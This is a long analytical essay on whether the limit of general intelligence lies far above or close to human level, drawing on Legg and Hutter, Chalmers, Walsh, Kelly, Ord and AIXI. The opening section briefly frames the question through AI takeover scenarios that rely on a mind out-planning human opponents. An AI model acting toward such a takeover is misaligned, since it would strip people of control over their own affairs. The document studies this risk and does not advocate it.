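# Whether the limit of general intelligence lies far above humans or close to them

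## What a ceiling on general intelligence would be

General intelligence is the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, as opposed to skill at one task. A chess program can beat every human at chess but do nothing else, while the people it beats can also cook, argue in court and learn Portuguese. The ceiling on general intelligence is the highest level that any mind, evolved or engineered, could reach. Nobody knows where that ceiling lies. The far-ceiling claim is that it lies far above the most able humans, and the near-ceiling claim is that it lies only slightly above them.

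The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, trace the idea of a machine far more intelligent than humans to I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, and then to Nick Bostrom. In 1965 Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the intellectual activities of any person. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* applied that word to any intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain of interest. The technology writer Kevin Kelly questioned this idea in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), asking what evidence anyone has that the limit is not us: "Why can't we be at the maximum?"

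The answer matters for catastrophic risk because many accounts of an AI takeover rely on a mind that out-plans every human opponent. No such mind can exist if the ceiling is close to human level, and the danger would have to come from other advantages, such as speed, numbers or control of weapons. If the ceiling is far above humans, people may one day live alongside an AI whose plans they cannot check.

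### Two claims, each of which could be false

The definition of general intelligence above follows the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), they combined the common features of earlier definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They turned this into a formal score in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), but left out limits on resources because they considered adding them "either superfluous, or wrong". Other researchers make those limits central. According to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the AI researcher François Chollet treats intelligence as capability per unit of input, so a system gets credit for learning from little data or with little computing power.

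Where the ceiling lies depends on whether we count the time a mind takes. A program that solves any puzzle by trying every answer for a trillion years is useless unless we ignore the time it takes, in which case it is brilliant. So anyone who makes a claim about the limit has to specify whether they mean a logical, physical or practical one. A logical limit applies to any mind, whatever its resources. A physical limit applies to any mind made of the matter and energy in this universe. A practical limit applies to the minds that people can actually build with the methods, machines and data they have.

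The far-ceiling claim is that some physically possible mind would beat the most able humans by a wide margin on nearly every broad kind of cognitive task. A margin is wide if a team of the best human specialists could not close it even with years to work. The near-ceiling claim is that the best possible performance on most kinds of task is only slightly better than what such specialists already achieve. The two claims can't both be true, but both are false if the margins are wide on half the tasks and thin on the rest, or moderate on all of them. Anyone who thinks one of the claims must be true therefore needs to argue for that.

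The pseudonymous writer DragonGod states the near-ceiling claim plainly in the online post *why do people think humans are stupid*. DragonGod grants that other minds could process faster, hold more in working memory and recall things sooner, but denies that any of them would have a further cognitive skill, on the level of complex language or symbolic thought, that humans lack. However, because goals have deadlines, a mind of human quality that ran a thousand times faster would reach many goals that people miss, which would make it more intelligent than people on Legg and Hutter's definition. A defender of the near-ceiling claim has to hold speed and memory fixed in the comparison, or show that more of them would make little difference.

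### Speed of approach, returns and power

People often argue about the ceiling using evidence about something else, most commonly progress in AI. Ord uses the standard equation for growth that levels off, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, in which A is capability, k is the initial growth rate and K is the height of the plateau. k and K are independent, so growth at any initial rate can end at a low or a high plateau. While A is small compared with K, the second term has little effect. If A starts at 1, a plateau at 1,000 slows early growth by 0.1% and a plateau at a million slows it by 0.0001%, a difference too small for any realistic measurement of early progress to detect.

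The speed of progress can also be limited when no ceiling is near. Ord thinks each round of AI improvement probably has a minimum duration. For example, designing the next generation of chip-making machines can take decades, and designing a better training run takes months. If every round multiplies capability by the same factor and no round can take less than the minimum, capability settles into steady exponential growth. It may still be far below any ceiling at that point.

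The returns to intelligence are how much more an agent achieves in the world for each gain in intelligence. Kelly attacks what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of thinking holds progress back. He argues that nobody will learn how cells age by reading and contemplating the existing literature, because the experiments take calendar time, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider. The collider example goes too far, since a better physicist might find things in old data that everyone else had missed. But his general point is sound as a claim about returns, because a mind could be far more intelligent than humans and still have to wait three years for a clinical trial.

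Even if intelligence is defined as the ability to reach goals, a more intelligent agent does not necessarily reach more of them in the world people live in. The definition covers a wide variety of environments, and that world is only one of them. An agent can do far better across that variety and still gain little in a particular environment where equipment and waiting limit how fast work gets done.

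The height of the ceiling does not affect who has power. A head of state of ordinary ability has more power than a genius in a prison cell. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a 2025 essay on AI as a "normal technology" quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), split intelligence into capability and power, and expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations. Whether they are right about control depends on access, money, law and weapons.

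### Six places where the climb could stop

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling at which a self-improving AI might level off. The right-hand column below, added for this report, classifies them by the three sorts of limit.

| Kind of ceiling | What stops the climb | Sort of limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence itself | Even an optimal reasoner has to run experiments, can lose an unbalanced game, and may be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents | Logical, partly physical |
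| Intelligence per unit of resource | The solar system has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy, and growth beyond it is slow | Physical |
| Hardware paradigm | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of the physical limits on computing | Practical |
| Algorithmic paradigm | The best possible neural network may fall far short of what the same computing power allows | Practical |
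| Training data | The available data lack much about many domains, especially what people cannot put into words | Practical |
| Earlier limits | Shortcomings of the starting AI stall the climb before any of the above | Practical |

Ord calls a game unbalanced when one side starts with a disadvantage that skill cannot overcome. For example, a perfect chess player who starts without a queen can lose to a good one.

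The far-ceiling and near-ceiling claims are about the top two rows. The other four rows are about how far a particular engineering programme will get, and confusing the two groups leads to mistakes in both directions. If AI systems stalled tomorrow at about the level of a good professional because developers had run out of useful training data, that would be a practical limit near human level, but the far-ceiling claim could still be true. In the other direction, Ord complains that discussions of self-improving AI sometimes assume the process would stop only at the limits of intelligence, and then model the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. A real process might stop well short of those limits, and two such processes need not stop at the same level.

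### The average person and the best person

"Human level" can mean several things. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) sets the threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult", which is above the human average and well below the human best. We learn nothing about the ceiling when an AI reaches this threshold, because many humans reach it too.

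The ceiling on the general intelligence of a physical mind is at least as high as the level the most able person has reached. It may be much higher, as chess illustrates. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, point out that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player in history, is much better than most humans and much worse than the best programs. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. Someone who had seen club players and Carlsen play, but never a computer, could easily have thought he was near the limit of the game.

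No single person is the best mathematician, the best negotiator and the best surgeon. A mind that only equalled the best human performance in every field would therefore have more general intelligence than anyone who has ever lived. Unless some trade-off makes that combination impossible, even a strict version of the near-ceiling claim has to allow for such a mind, which arguments for the claim tend to leave out.

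Writers disagree about how large the gap between average and the best human intelligence is compared with the differences across the animal kingdom. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) treats the gap between a mouse and an average person as immeasurably greater than the gap between that person and Einstein. *The range of human intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, argues that the human range is substantial compared with the space below it, and explicitly leaves aside how far possible minds extend above it.

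### Whether there is one scale at all

Asking how high the ceiling is assumes that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, which Kelly denies. If it could, he argues, zoologists could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and they cannot. A squirrel remembers where it left thousands of acorns, which no human could do, but it is less intelligent in other ways. Human thinking also combines many abilities, so Kelly considers the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless.

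Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the case more carefully. They accept that general intelligence is the capacity to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, but deny that anyone can reduce it to one number without arbitrary choices. There are too many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them. If one model gives a system an intelligence score of 3.56, another, about equally plausible model will give it a very different score. They expect AI to be what they call strange intelligence, superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, with errors that few humans would make.

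Whether a machine or a person ranks higher on general intelligence can depend on how their scores are combined. Suppose a machine scores 90 and 10 on two kinds of task, and a person scores 40 on both. The machine has the higher ordinary average, 50 to 40, but the person has the higher geometric mean, 40 to 30, because the geometric mean penalises uneven scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses a single parameter, p, to set how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the score is the ordinary average, and lower values penalise imbalance more. The task scores alone don't determine which p is right.

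If the machine instead scores 90 and 60, it beats the person on every such average with positive weights, because it is ahead on both tasks. The main reply to the objection is that one mind can exceed another on nearly every dimension at once, and then nobody needs a common scale to say which is ahead. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), a parody dated April 1, makes this point by arguing that no machine could be larger than a human. It says that largeness can be measured by height, volume, weight or the logarithm of girth times the square of height, and that any machine would surely be larger on some measures and smaller on others. The argument fails because a cargo ship is larger than a human on all of these measures.

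A bigger ship tends to be bigger in every direction, but mental abilities might compete with one another. Kelly thinks they do. He cites an engineer's maxim that nobody can optimise every dimension, and concludes that a mind built to do everything will do nothing as well as a specialist does. Goldfeder and colleagues argue similarly that a fixed amount of energy achieves more when used on a few tasks than on many. This is plausible for minds with equal resources, but the claim that the ceiling is far above humans does not require equal resources, and a large enough mind could contain the specialists. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests building a generalist by networking specialists together, though it also warns that very different intelligences may be hard to connect. Goldfeder and colleagues object to the word "general" but still want AI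 that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, so one can reject generality and still believe that the ceiling is far above humans.

Benchmark scores from AI models give some evidence on whether abilities compete. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) treated the models as if they were people sitting a battery of tests. All 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive. On five benchmarks and 19 models, one underlying factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 60 percent in typical human tests. Krakauer notes that this is partly an artefact, because later models are better at everything. The pattern may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, the single factor explained 92 percent of the variation for models from 2023 to early 2024 and 64 percent for those since September 2024, though the latter figure rests on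 four models. The results do not rule out trade-offs at a fixed model size, but they suggest that trade-offs have not stopped developers from making models better across the board as resources and methods improved.

So Kelly's objection rules out a single score for intelligence, but not the claim that the ceiling is far above humans. It weakens the claim that the ceiling is near at least as much, because calling a ceiling near also assumes a single scale. Kelly can ask whether humans are already at the maximum only for one dimension at a time, and he himself says that calculators and search engines have passed humans on some dimensions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise a narrower doubt that is harder to dismiss. They think AI will probably never outperform people at virtually everything, because minds with different architectures keep different strengths. That is a forecast about the machines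 people will build, and even if it is right, the ceiling could still be far above humans if people stayed better in a few specialities, though not if they stayed better in many.

The reply does not establish how far the ceiling is above humans. Ord points out that even if everyone agreed on how to rank minds, they would still lack a unit for measuring the distance between them. Elo, the chess rating, is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and every additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A program 800 points above Carlsen is twice as far ahead of him as a program 400 points above if one counts points, but ten times as far if one counts odds, and neither is the true measure. Calling the ceiling far away is therefore a claim about what a mind near it could do that the best humans could not, which has to be worked out task by task.

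## The argument that the ceiling is either very far or very near

A person can be unsure which of the two claims is true and still think that one of them probably is. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Possible levels of general intelligence span a wide range.
2. Unless something ties the ceiling to the human level, a ceiling just above humans would be a coincidence.
3. If something does tie the ceiling to the human level, the ceiling is near.
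4. So the least likely case is a ceiling moderately above humans.

The ceiling here is the physical one. The argument is a reconstruction and belongs to no particular author. Writers have mostly defended or attacked its separate steps in a debate about whether AI could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one.

A tie is any fact that keeps two levels close together. The tallest redwoods are probably close to the greatest height a tree can reach, because they compete for light and keep growing until they can barely lift water to their top leaves. Nothing similar connects the speed of a cheetah with the greatest speed possible on land. Cheetahs run at about 100 kilometres an hour, and the record for a car is above 1,200. Much of the argument depends on whether human intelligence is more like the height of a redwood or the speed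 of a cheetah.

### The argument in numbers

An example with invented probabilities shows how the steps of the argument combine. Suppose someone gives 30 percent to a tie that holds the ceiling within a factor of 2 of the human level. They spread the other 70 percent over ceilings from 1 to 1,000,000 times the human level, evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each of the six tenfold steps gets 11.7 percent. Ceilings between 1 and 2 times the human level take up about three tenths of the first step, or 3.5 percent. Ceilings from 2 to 10 get the rest of that step, 8.2 percent, and the five steps beyond 10 get 58.3 percent. The first row of the table shows these shares, with the 30 percent for the tie added to the 3.5 percent. The other rows change only the top of the range.

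| Top of the range (times human level) | Ceiling within a factor of 2 | Ceiling between 2 and 10 | Ceiling beyond 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 | 34% | 8% | 58% |
| 100 | 41% | 24% | 35% |
| 50 | 42% | 29% | 29% |

How unlikely the middle case is depends heavily on the first premise. If the top of the range is 100, the middle case is three times as likely as it is with a top of a million. If the top is 50, the middle and far cases are equally likely, and if it is any lower, the far case is the least likely of the three.

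The conclusion also depends on the chance of a tie. If the range runs to a million but the chance of a tie is below about 6 percent, the near case becomes the least likely. Someone who sees no reason to believe in a tie should therefore expect a far ceiling, not one that is either very far or very near. Evidence could raise or lower the 30 percent, and the apparent lack of superhuman schemes in history may be such evidence.

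Even in the first row, a ceiling of 5 times the human level is not especially improbable. The even spread gives the range from 1 to 10 times the human level the same probability as the range from 1,000 to 10,000 times. The middle case has a low probability because it covers only a short range between a spike at the human level and a very long tail. If "moderately above humans" meant anything from 2 to 100 times the human level, its probability would be 20 percent.

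A worse problem is the missing unit that Ord pointed out. "Times human level" assumes a ratio scale, like the one for weight, and nobody has one for intelligence. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, concedes that if his own argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. The AI researcher Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

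Rescaling weakens this argument in the same way. Suppose a second researcher measures the same minds on a scale where each tenfold increase on the old scale is a doubling, so the old range of 1 to 1,000,000 becomes 1 to 64. The person in the example has the same beliefs about every possible mind, but their probabilities are now 42 percent within a factor of 2, 27 percent between 2 and 10, and 31 percent beyond 10, nearly closing the gap in the middle.

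Chalmers deals with the problem by considering only measures that fit people's intuitive sense of who is far more intelligent than whom. That is reasonable, but no one can test intuitions about minds far above Einstein. It seems safer to drop the multiples and ask what a mind at the ceiling could do. In the middle case, it would clearly beat the best human specialists at most things, but a large team of them could match its work given a few years. Such a ceiling isn't obviously improbable, and no one can show by arithmetic that it is.

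### How wide the range is

People usually support the first premise by pointing to the size of the space of possible minds. In Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, Chalmers says that the hundred billion or so humans who have ever lived occupy "just the tiniest corner" of it. That is surely right, but it concerns how much minds can vary rather than how intelligent they can be. In noughts and crosses, the player who moves first has more than 10^40 different plans for their first three moves, if a plan has to cover every reply. Even the best plan guarantees only a draw, which a bright eight-year-old can also manage. The space of possible minds could likewise be huge without containing any that are much more intelligent than humans.

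A better reason is that intelligence already varies widely among physical systems. Chalmers gives this reason in *The Singularity: A Reply*, a later response to his critics. One of them, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, had argued that machines limited to ordinary computation could never build a machine that does more than ordinary computation, and so could never reach superintelligence. Chalmers answers that superintelligence doesn't require more than ordinary computation. Even if humans are ordinary computing systems, that class includes mice, apes, average people and Einstein, who differ greatly in intelligence, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think any human is near the top of it.

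The range of intelligence from mice to Einstein is evidence that small changes in how a brain is built can enormously change what it can do. It would be a little odd if further improvements stopped being possible exactly at the best human brain. But the whole range lies at or below the human best, so using it to estimate how far intelligence can go beyond Einstein requires extrapolation.

Some writers try to support the extrapolation by arguing that the human part of the scale is tiny. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, by the physicist Fox (2024), quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky says people imagine the "village idiot" and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, when the two are nearly indistinguishable points on the scale of possible minds. AI Impacts has collected contrary evidence. On some cognitive tasks, the best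 people outperform others by such large multiples that the distance from mediocrity to genius could be many times the distance below mediocrity. The group adds that such multiples may be uncommon, and that learning or non-cognitive skills may partly explain them.

Neither side of that dispute offers much evidence about where the ceiling is. The image of two nearly identical points assumes that the scale is very long, so it can't be evidence for that length. The performance multiples compare people only with each other, so they don't measure anything above the best person. They do make a short scale slightly more plausible, because they weaken the impression that all humans are clustered at the bottom.

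### Whether a near ceiling would be a coincidence

The second premise, as Chalmers puts it, is that it would be surprising if evolution had recently hit, or come close to, an upper bound on intelligence. The reasoning is that the human level reflects what helped a line of African primates survive and reproduce, while the ceiling follows from logic and physics. If two levels have separate causes and could each have taken many values, we should not expect them to match.

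In his later reply Chalmers calls a near match "extremely surprising", while admitting that he has no knockdown argument that far-greater-than-human intelligence is possible. He is answering the AI researcher Drew McDermott. According to Chalmers, McDermott agrees that it would be surprising if the lowest level of intelligence that can support a civilisation were also the highest level possible, and accepts that machines could be more intelligent than the most intelligent human. But he doubts that machines could be as far above the best human as the best human is above a mouse, which is how Chalmers defines superintelligence.

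McDermott's position is consistent, and it covers most of the middle case. Chalmers goes from "it would be surprising if the levels were equal" to "it would be surprising if they were close". The second claim is stronger, and how much stronger depends on the width of the range. If the range is very wide, the ceiling is unlikely to be near the human level, whether "near" means within 2 times or within 10 times that level. If the range is narrow, a ceiling at 5 times the human level needs no special explanation.

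Walsh is more even-handed about limits than either of them. He sees no reason to suppose that humans are at or close to the limit of intelligence, but also little reason why any such limit must be far beyond us. He is arguing against the idea that machine intelligence would grow exponentially once it surpassed ours, not for a ceiling near human level. In the same paper, he predicts machines with superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years.

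The either/or argument shows that someone who has no idea where the limit lies within a wide range should think it is probably far from humans, because most of the range is far from them. Their uncertainty therefore doesn't make near and far equally likely. Walsh says only that the limit need not be far away, which is compatible with its probably being far away. To resist the argument, he would have to say that he also has no idea how wide the range is. That is a reasonable answer, and I think it is the best one available to a sceptic.

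Walsh gives one example of how a limit could lie near the human level. Dunbar's number is an estimate, somewhere between 100 and 250, of how many stable relationships one person can maintain. Walsh suggests that intelligence may run into similar limits, which emerge from its own complexity rather than from the laws of physics. However, Dunbar's number comes from a correlation between brain size and group size across primates. By that correlation, an animal with a bigger brain would have a higher number, so the example illustrates a limit on one size of brain, not on all minds.

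In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2017) answers Walsh point by point. He agrees that limits exist but says they "may be far beyond our capacity to get to them in practice", in which case nobody watching an intelligence explosion would notice them. He calls it an open question whether self-improving machines would meet a limit at all. Both authors say that nobody knows where the ceiling is, and each stresses the possibility that suits his view of the intelligence explosion.

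### Tight ties and loose ties

The third premise holds only if the ceiling is closely tied to the human level, although it sounds true by definition. A fact could connect the two and still leave the ceiling several times higher, and we should then expect the middle case.

*Limits to Learning*, an online post, argues that the available data fundamentally limit what people call intelligence. If so, the limit for a machine that learned mainly from human writing would depend on what humans know. But the machine could read all of that writing, which no human can, so it might end up well above every individual person, though not incomprehensibly far above them. This would be a practical limit for the machines people now build. It would be a physical limit only if no mind could get better data by running its own experiments.

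Another post, *How Smart Are Humans?*, defends the middle case. It hypothesizes that humans are only somewhat more intelligent than other primates, perhaps 1.5 times, and that most of the visible difference comes from a single jump, the acquisition of language. Such a jump may not be repeatable, in which case we should perhaps expect "AI geniuses, but not AI gods". The post itself mentions board games as a counterexample, since programs there went quickly from below human performance to far above it. The reasoning also has a gap. The single jump to language is a reason not to count on a second one, but it gives little evidence about how far ordinary, gradual improvement could go in a mind that does not have to fit inside a skull.

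Most arguments that tie the limit of intelligence closely to the human level rely on universality, the idea that a mind able to understand anything has nothing further to gain. Yampolskiy mentions a related idea, that a person with unlimited time and paper can compute anything a computer can, to explain why some experts think the human level is special. Even if universality did limit the quality of thought, minds could still become faster or more numerous. Chalmers asks us to imagine a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years (about 158 million seconds). He thinks such a being would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs, even if none of its individual thoughts were better than a genius's.

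Walsh objects to arguments from speed on the grounds that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has tried giving a dog thousands of years of training, and that IQ tests have time limits, so speed alone would raise a score. The first reply is not very convincing, but Walsh's example also gives little support to the claim that the ceiling is near. The dog fails because it lacks the underlying ability. A physicist already has the ability to do physics, and if sped up would get through a career's worth of thinking in a morning. Extra speed counts as extra intelligence on Legg and Hutter's definition, so a limit on the quality of thought alone does not make the ceiling near.

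Fox considers and rejects a different argument for a near ceiling. If for every activity in which machines dominate humans, such as chess, there is another in which humans dominate machines, such as perception, then these advantages would balance out, and machines could have general intelligence without ever having much more of it than people do. Fox replies that this view will become harder to defend as machines overtake people in more fields, and that it depends on a parochial scale with a mouse at one end and Einstein at the other.

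The first reply relies on a trend continuing, which is a fair bet. The second is weak because, as already described, it assumes a long scale. A stronger objection is that levelling out also needs a coincidence. Machines have strengths and weaknesses, but that alone doesn't make them cancel out at the human level rather than at half or twenty times that level. Someone would have to find a trade-off that holds for minds of every size and balances at the human level, and that trade-off would itself be a tie.

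Fox also argues that a limit on computing power need not stop machines from becoming more intelligent. He uses Bostrom's equation, in which the rate of change in intelligence equals optimisation power (the effort put into improving a system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). Even if effort stops growing, progress can continue as long as recalcitrance stays low enough. This is correct, but the equation describes the speed of progress. Recalcitrance would become infinite at a ceiling, and the equation does not determine where that happens.

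### Whether human-level AI can be extended

One way to test for a tight tie is to ask whether people who had built a human-level AI could improve it. Chalmers argues that they probably could, because they would probably have built it by an "extendible method", one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction makes human-level minds, but it isn't extendible, because parents can't make more intelligent children by getting better at conceiving. Brain emulation, which means copying a brain's workings into a computer, isn't extendible either, because past a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are extendible, since almost every program so far has had room for improvement.

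An opponent could say that humans are at a limit point, either because no system can be more intelligent or because humans are on a local peak, with higher peaks elsewhere but no easy path to them. Chalmers finds neither very plausible in advance. He thinks a local peak is unlikely to trap designers, because intelligence can vary in an enormous number of directions and designers, unlike evolution, can jump to a promising design some distance away. Even a local peak would be only a practical limit, and the ceiling could still be far above it.

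Walsh doubts the step about machine learning. He says learning algorithms often reach a limit on a task that no amount of tuning gets them past. He also wrote in 2016 that deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech but had not improved deep learning itself, and that human researchers had made every improvement to the algorithms. But Chalmers's step works just as well if people make the improvements.

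Even if this argument succeeds, it rules out very little. Chalmers says it requires only a small, finite amount of extendibility, so it supports machines somewhat more intelligent than the best human, which is compatible with a ceiling near human level. To get from there to superintelligence, he needs the "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thinks the whole case may depend largely on this thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators concentrated on it.

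The thesis fails if returns diminish fast enough. In Chalmers's example, a gain of 10 percent leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Even if they continue forever, those gains compound to about 21 percent. Walsh makes the same point with a system that never gets beyond doubling its intelligence, however many times it improves itself. Yampolskiy replies that diminishing gains can also add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. Applied to Chalmers's example, that pattern would give gains of 10 percent, 5 percent, 3.3 percent and 2.5 percent. A machine that followed it would eventually pass any level, though it would need more than 600 generations just to double. The two patterns are identical for the first two generations and differ by less than one percentage point in the third, so we could not tell from a short record of AI improving AI which pattern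 the gains were following.

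## Limits set by mathematics and physics

Mathematics limits what any mind can calculate or predict, and physics limits how much calculation a given amount of matter and energy can carry out. These limits hold however fast AI improves. Their existence is widely accepted, but people disagree about how far below them humans are.

### A score with a maximum

Legg and Hutter's formal version of their definition gives every agent a number:

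Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, meaning a complete rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. A game of chess against a particular opponent could be one, with a reward for winning.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and that never pay out a total reward above 1.
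- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score, which always lies between 0 and 1.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments far more weight than complicated ones. An agent that earns the full reward of 1 in one environment and nothing in any other scores 0.125 if that environment's shortest program is 3 bits long, and about 0.001 if it is 10 bits long.

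Hutter's AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of its world, weighted as in the formula. It discards those that conflict with its observations, then picks the action with the highest expected reward across the rest. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that it chooses actions to maximise the score, which is a weighted average over environments. An agent built for one environment can still beat AIXI there.

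No computer can run AIXI, because its weights depend on K, which no program can calculate in general. Suppose a program could. Someone could use it to write a slightly longer program that goes through all strings of digits in order and prints the first one with a complexity above a billion bits. If this longer program takes up only a million bits, it prints a string that, by the definition of K, no program shorter than a billion bits can print. If it takes up more, a larger threshold produces the same contradiction.

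AIXI is therefore a logical limit that physical minds can approach but never reach. Genewein and colleagues note that programs can approximate it more closely with more computing power, although the resources that brute-force versions need grow very rapidly with each equal gain in intelligence.

Logical limits of this kind apply to people as well as machines, so they don't imply that the limit of intelligence is near human level. They also allow one mind to solve more cases than another. For example, no program can determine for every other program whether it will ever stop. But in 2024 an online collaboration proved that among the simplest model computers with five states, the longest-running one that eventually stops does so after 47,176,870 steps. Nobody has solved the same problem for six states, and no single method can solve it for every number of states. There will always be mathematical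 problems that are too hard for humans, but this doesn't establish how many of them a better mind could solve.

### Where humans fall on the scale

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asks whether a maximum score rules out an intelligence explosion. He imagines a world that consists only of chess games. The best way to play is to follow every line of play to the end of the game and choose accordingly. Intelligence in that world has an upper bound, but the calculation is so large that players can only approach the bound. In a world of noughts and crosses, players reach the bound easily and can then improve only in speed.

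Our world also has a maximum, AIXI's score, and Hutter says that how far below it humans fall is an open question. They may be so far below that machines could become incomprehensibly more intelligent. Or they may be close enough that even machines with enormous computing power would be only somewhat more intelligent, at least if they took in and put out information at rates comparable to ours. In that case, people could record a society of machines, play it back in slow motion and understand it. Hutter doubts that humans are already near-optimal at achieving goals, but writes that he "cannot rule it out either."

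He takes the idea seriously because behaviour that once looked irrational often turns out to be rational for the goal the person really had. This is weak evidence, because any behaviour is optimal for some goal. If we infer people's goals from what they do, everyone will seem close to optimal, including someone who loses every game of chess. He doubts the idea because humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, and he sees no good argument that humans are near the top even of what biology allows. Like Chalmers's argument from mice to Einstein, this extrapolates from lower levels of intelligence, but it at least relies on a real difference in what the animals can do.

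The score is little help in judging how close humans are to the limit. Nobody can calculate a person's score, and even if they could, the differences that matter to people might barely affect it. If the shortest program for the world we live in takes 1,000 bits, complete success in that world adds at most 2^(−1000) to the score, a number with about 300 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. Hutter argues that among agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage in score could decide who survives or who transforms the universe. So two agents with nearly the same score may differ greatly in what they can do.

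The ranking also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. If an interpreter between two languages is 100 bits long, switching languages can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, quotes an earlier finding that AIXI is the most intelligent agent only if the score uses AIXI's own reference machine. Bennett argues that the performance of any software depends on what interprets it, so nobody can state an objective limit for software alone.

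Bennett proposes a different bound. He argues that if all tasks are equally likely, the best learner adopts the least specific rule that still gives the right answers on the examples it has seen. The bound applies to a fixed "abstraction layer", roughly the body and hardware through which a mind acts, so better hardware can allow better performance. Bennett concludes that AGI will be "safer, but more limited, than theorised". But he is comparing it with AIXI, a theoretical agent that could consider every computable world at once, and a machine can be far more limited than AIXI while still being far more intelligent than any human.

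Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that a system's average score over all computable worlds may not be the right measure of its ability in our world. They suggest including only tasks of current or future human interest, though a strict restriction would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. The restricted score would be a better guide to the ceiling that matters to people, but its maximum would no longer be known.

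### Testing language models against an ideal

Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues tried to measure how far today's AI is from an ideal of this sort by testing language models on compression (*SuperARC*, *Nature Communications*, 2026). They reason that a short program that reproduces some data has captured a pattern in it, and can be run further to predict what comes next. Newton's laws compress a vast number of planetary observations in this way.

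The researchers gave each model 100 short sequences of zeros and ones and asked for a formula that would reproduce each one. They sorted the answers into formulas that captured a pattern, lists of the positions of the ones, plain copies of the sequence, and wrong answers. The score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100,

where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of pattern formulas, position lists and copies. Each δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the answers in that group compress the sequences. Wrong answers earn nothing, and a model that only makes copies can't score above 0.01.

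| System | Pattern formulas | Position lists | Copies | Wrong | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmic ideal | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0% | 81% | 0% | 19% | 0.033 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| ChatGPT-4o Mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

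ChatGPT-4.5 had the best score of the 28 models. Fifteen models, including most of the newest, got every sequence wrong.

The test uses the researchers' own method for estimating complexity both as the standard of measurement and as the ideal system. The ideal system's score therefore follows from the test's design, and the enormous gap in these numbers doesn't measure the distance to the ceiling. The results also include no human scores, so they can't show whether people are nearer to the ideal or to ChatGPT-5, and the researchers don't necessarily expect people to do well. Hector Zenil, who led the team, told Nautilus, in *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), that humans cannot be superintelligent because a superintelligence would have to be "superhuman and flawless", which places it above humans by definition.

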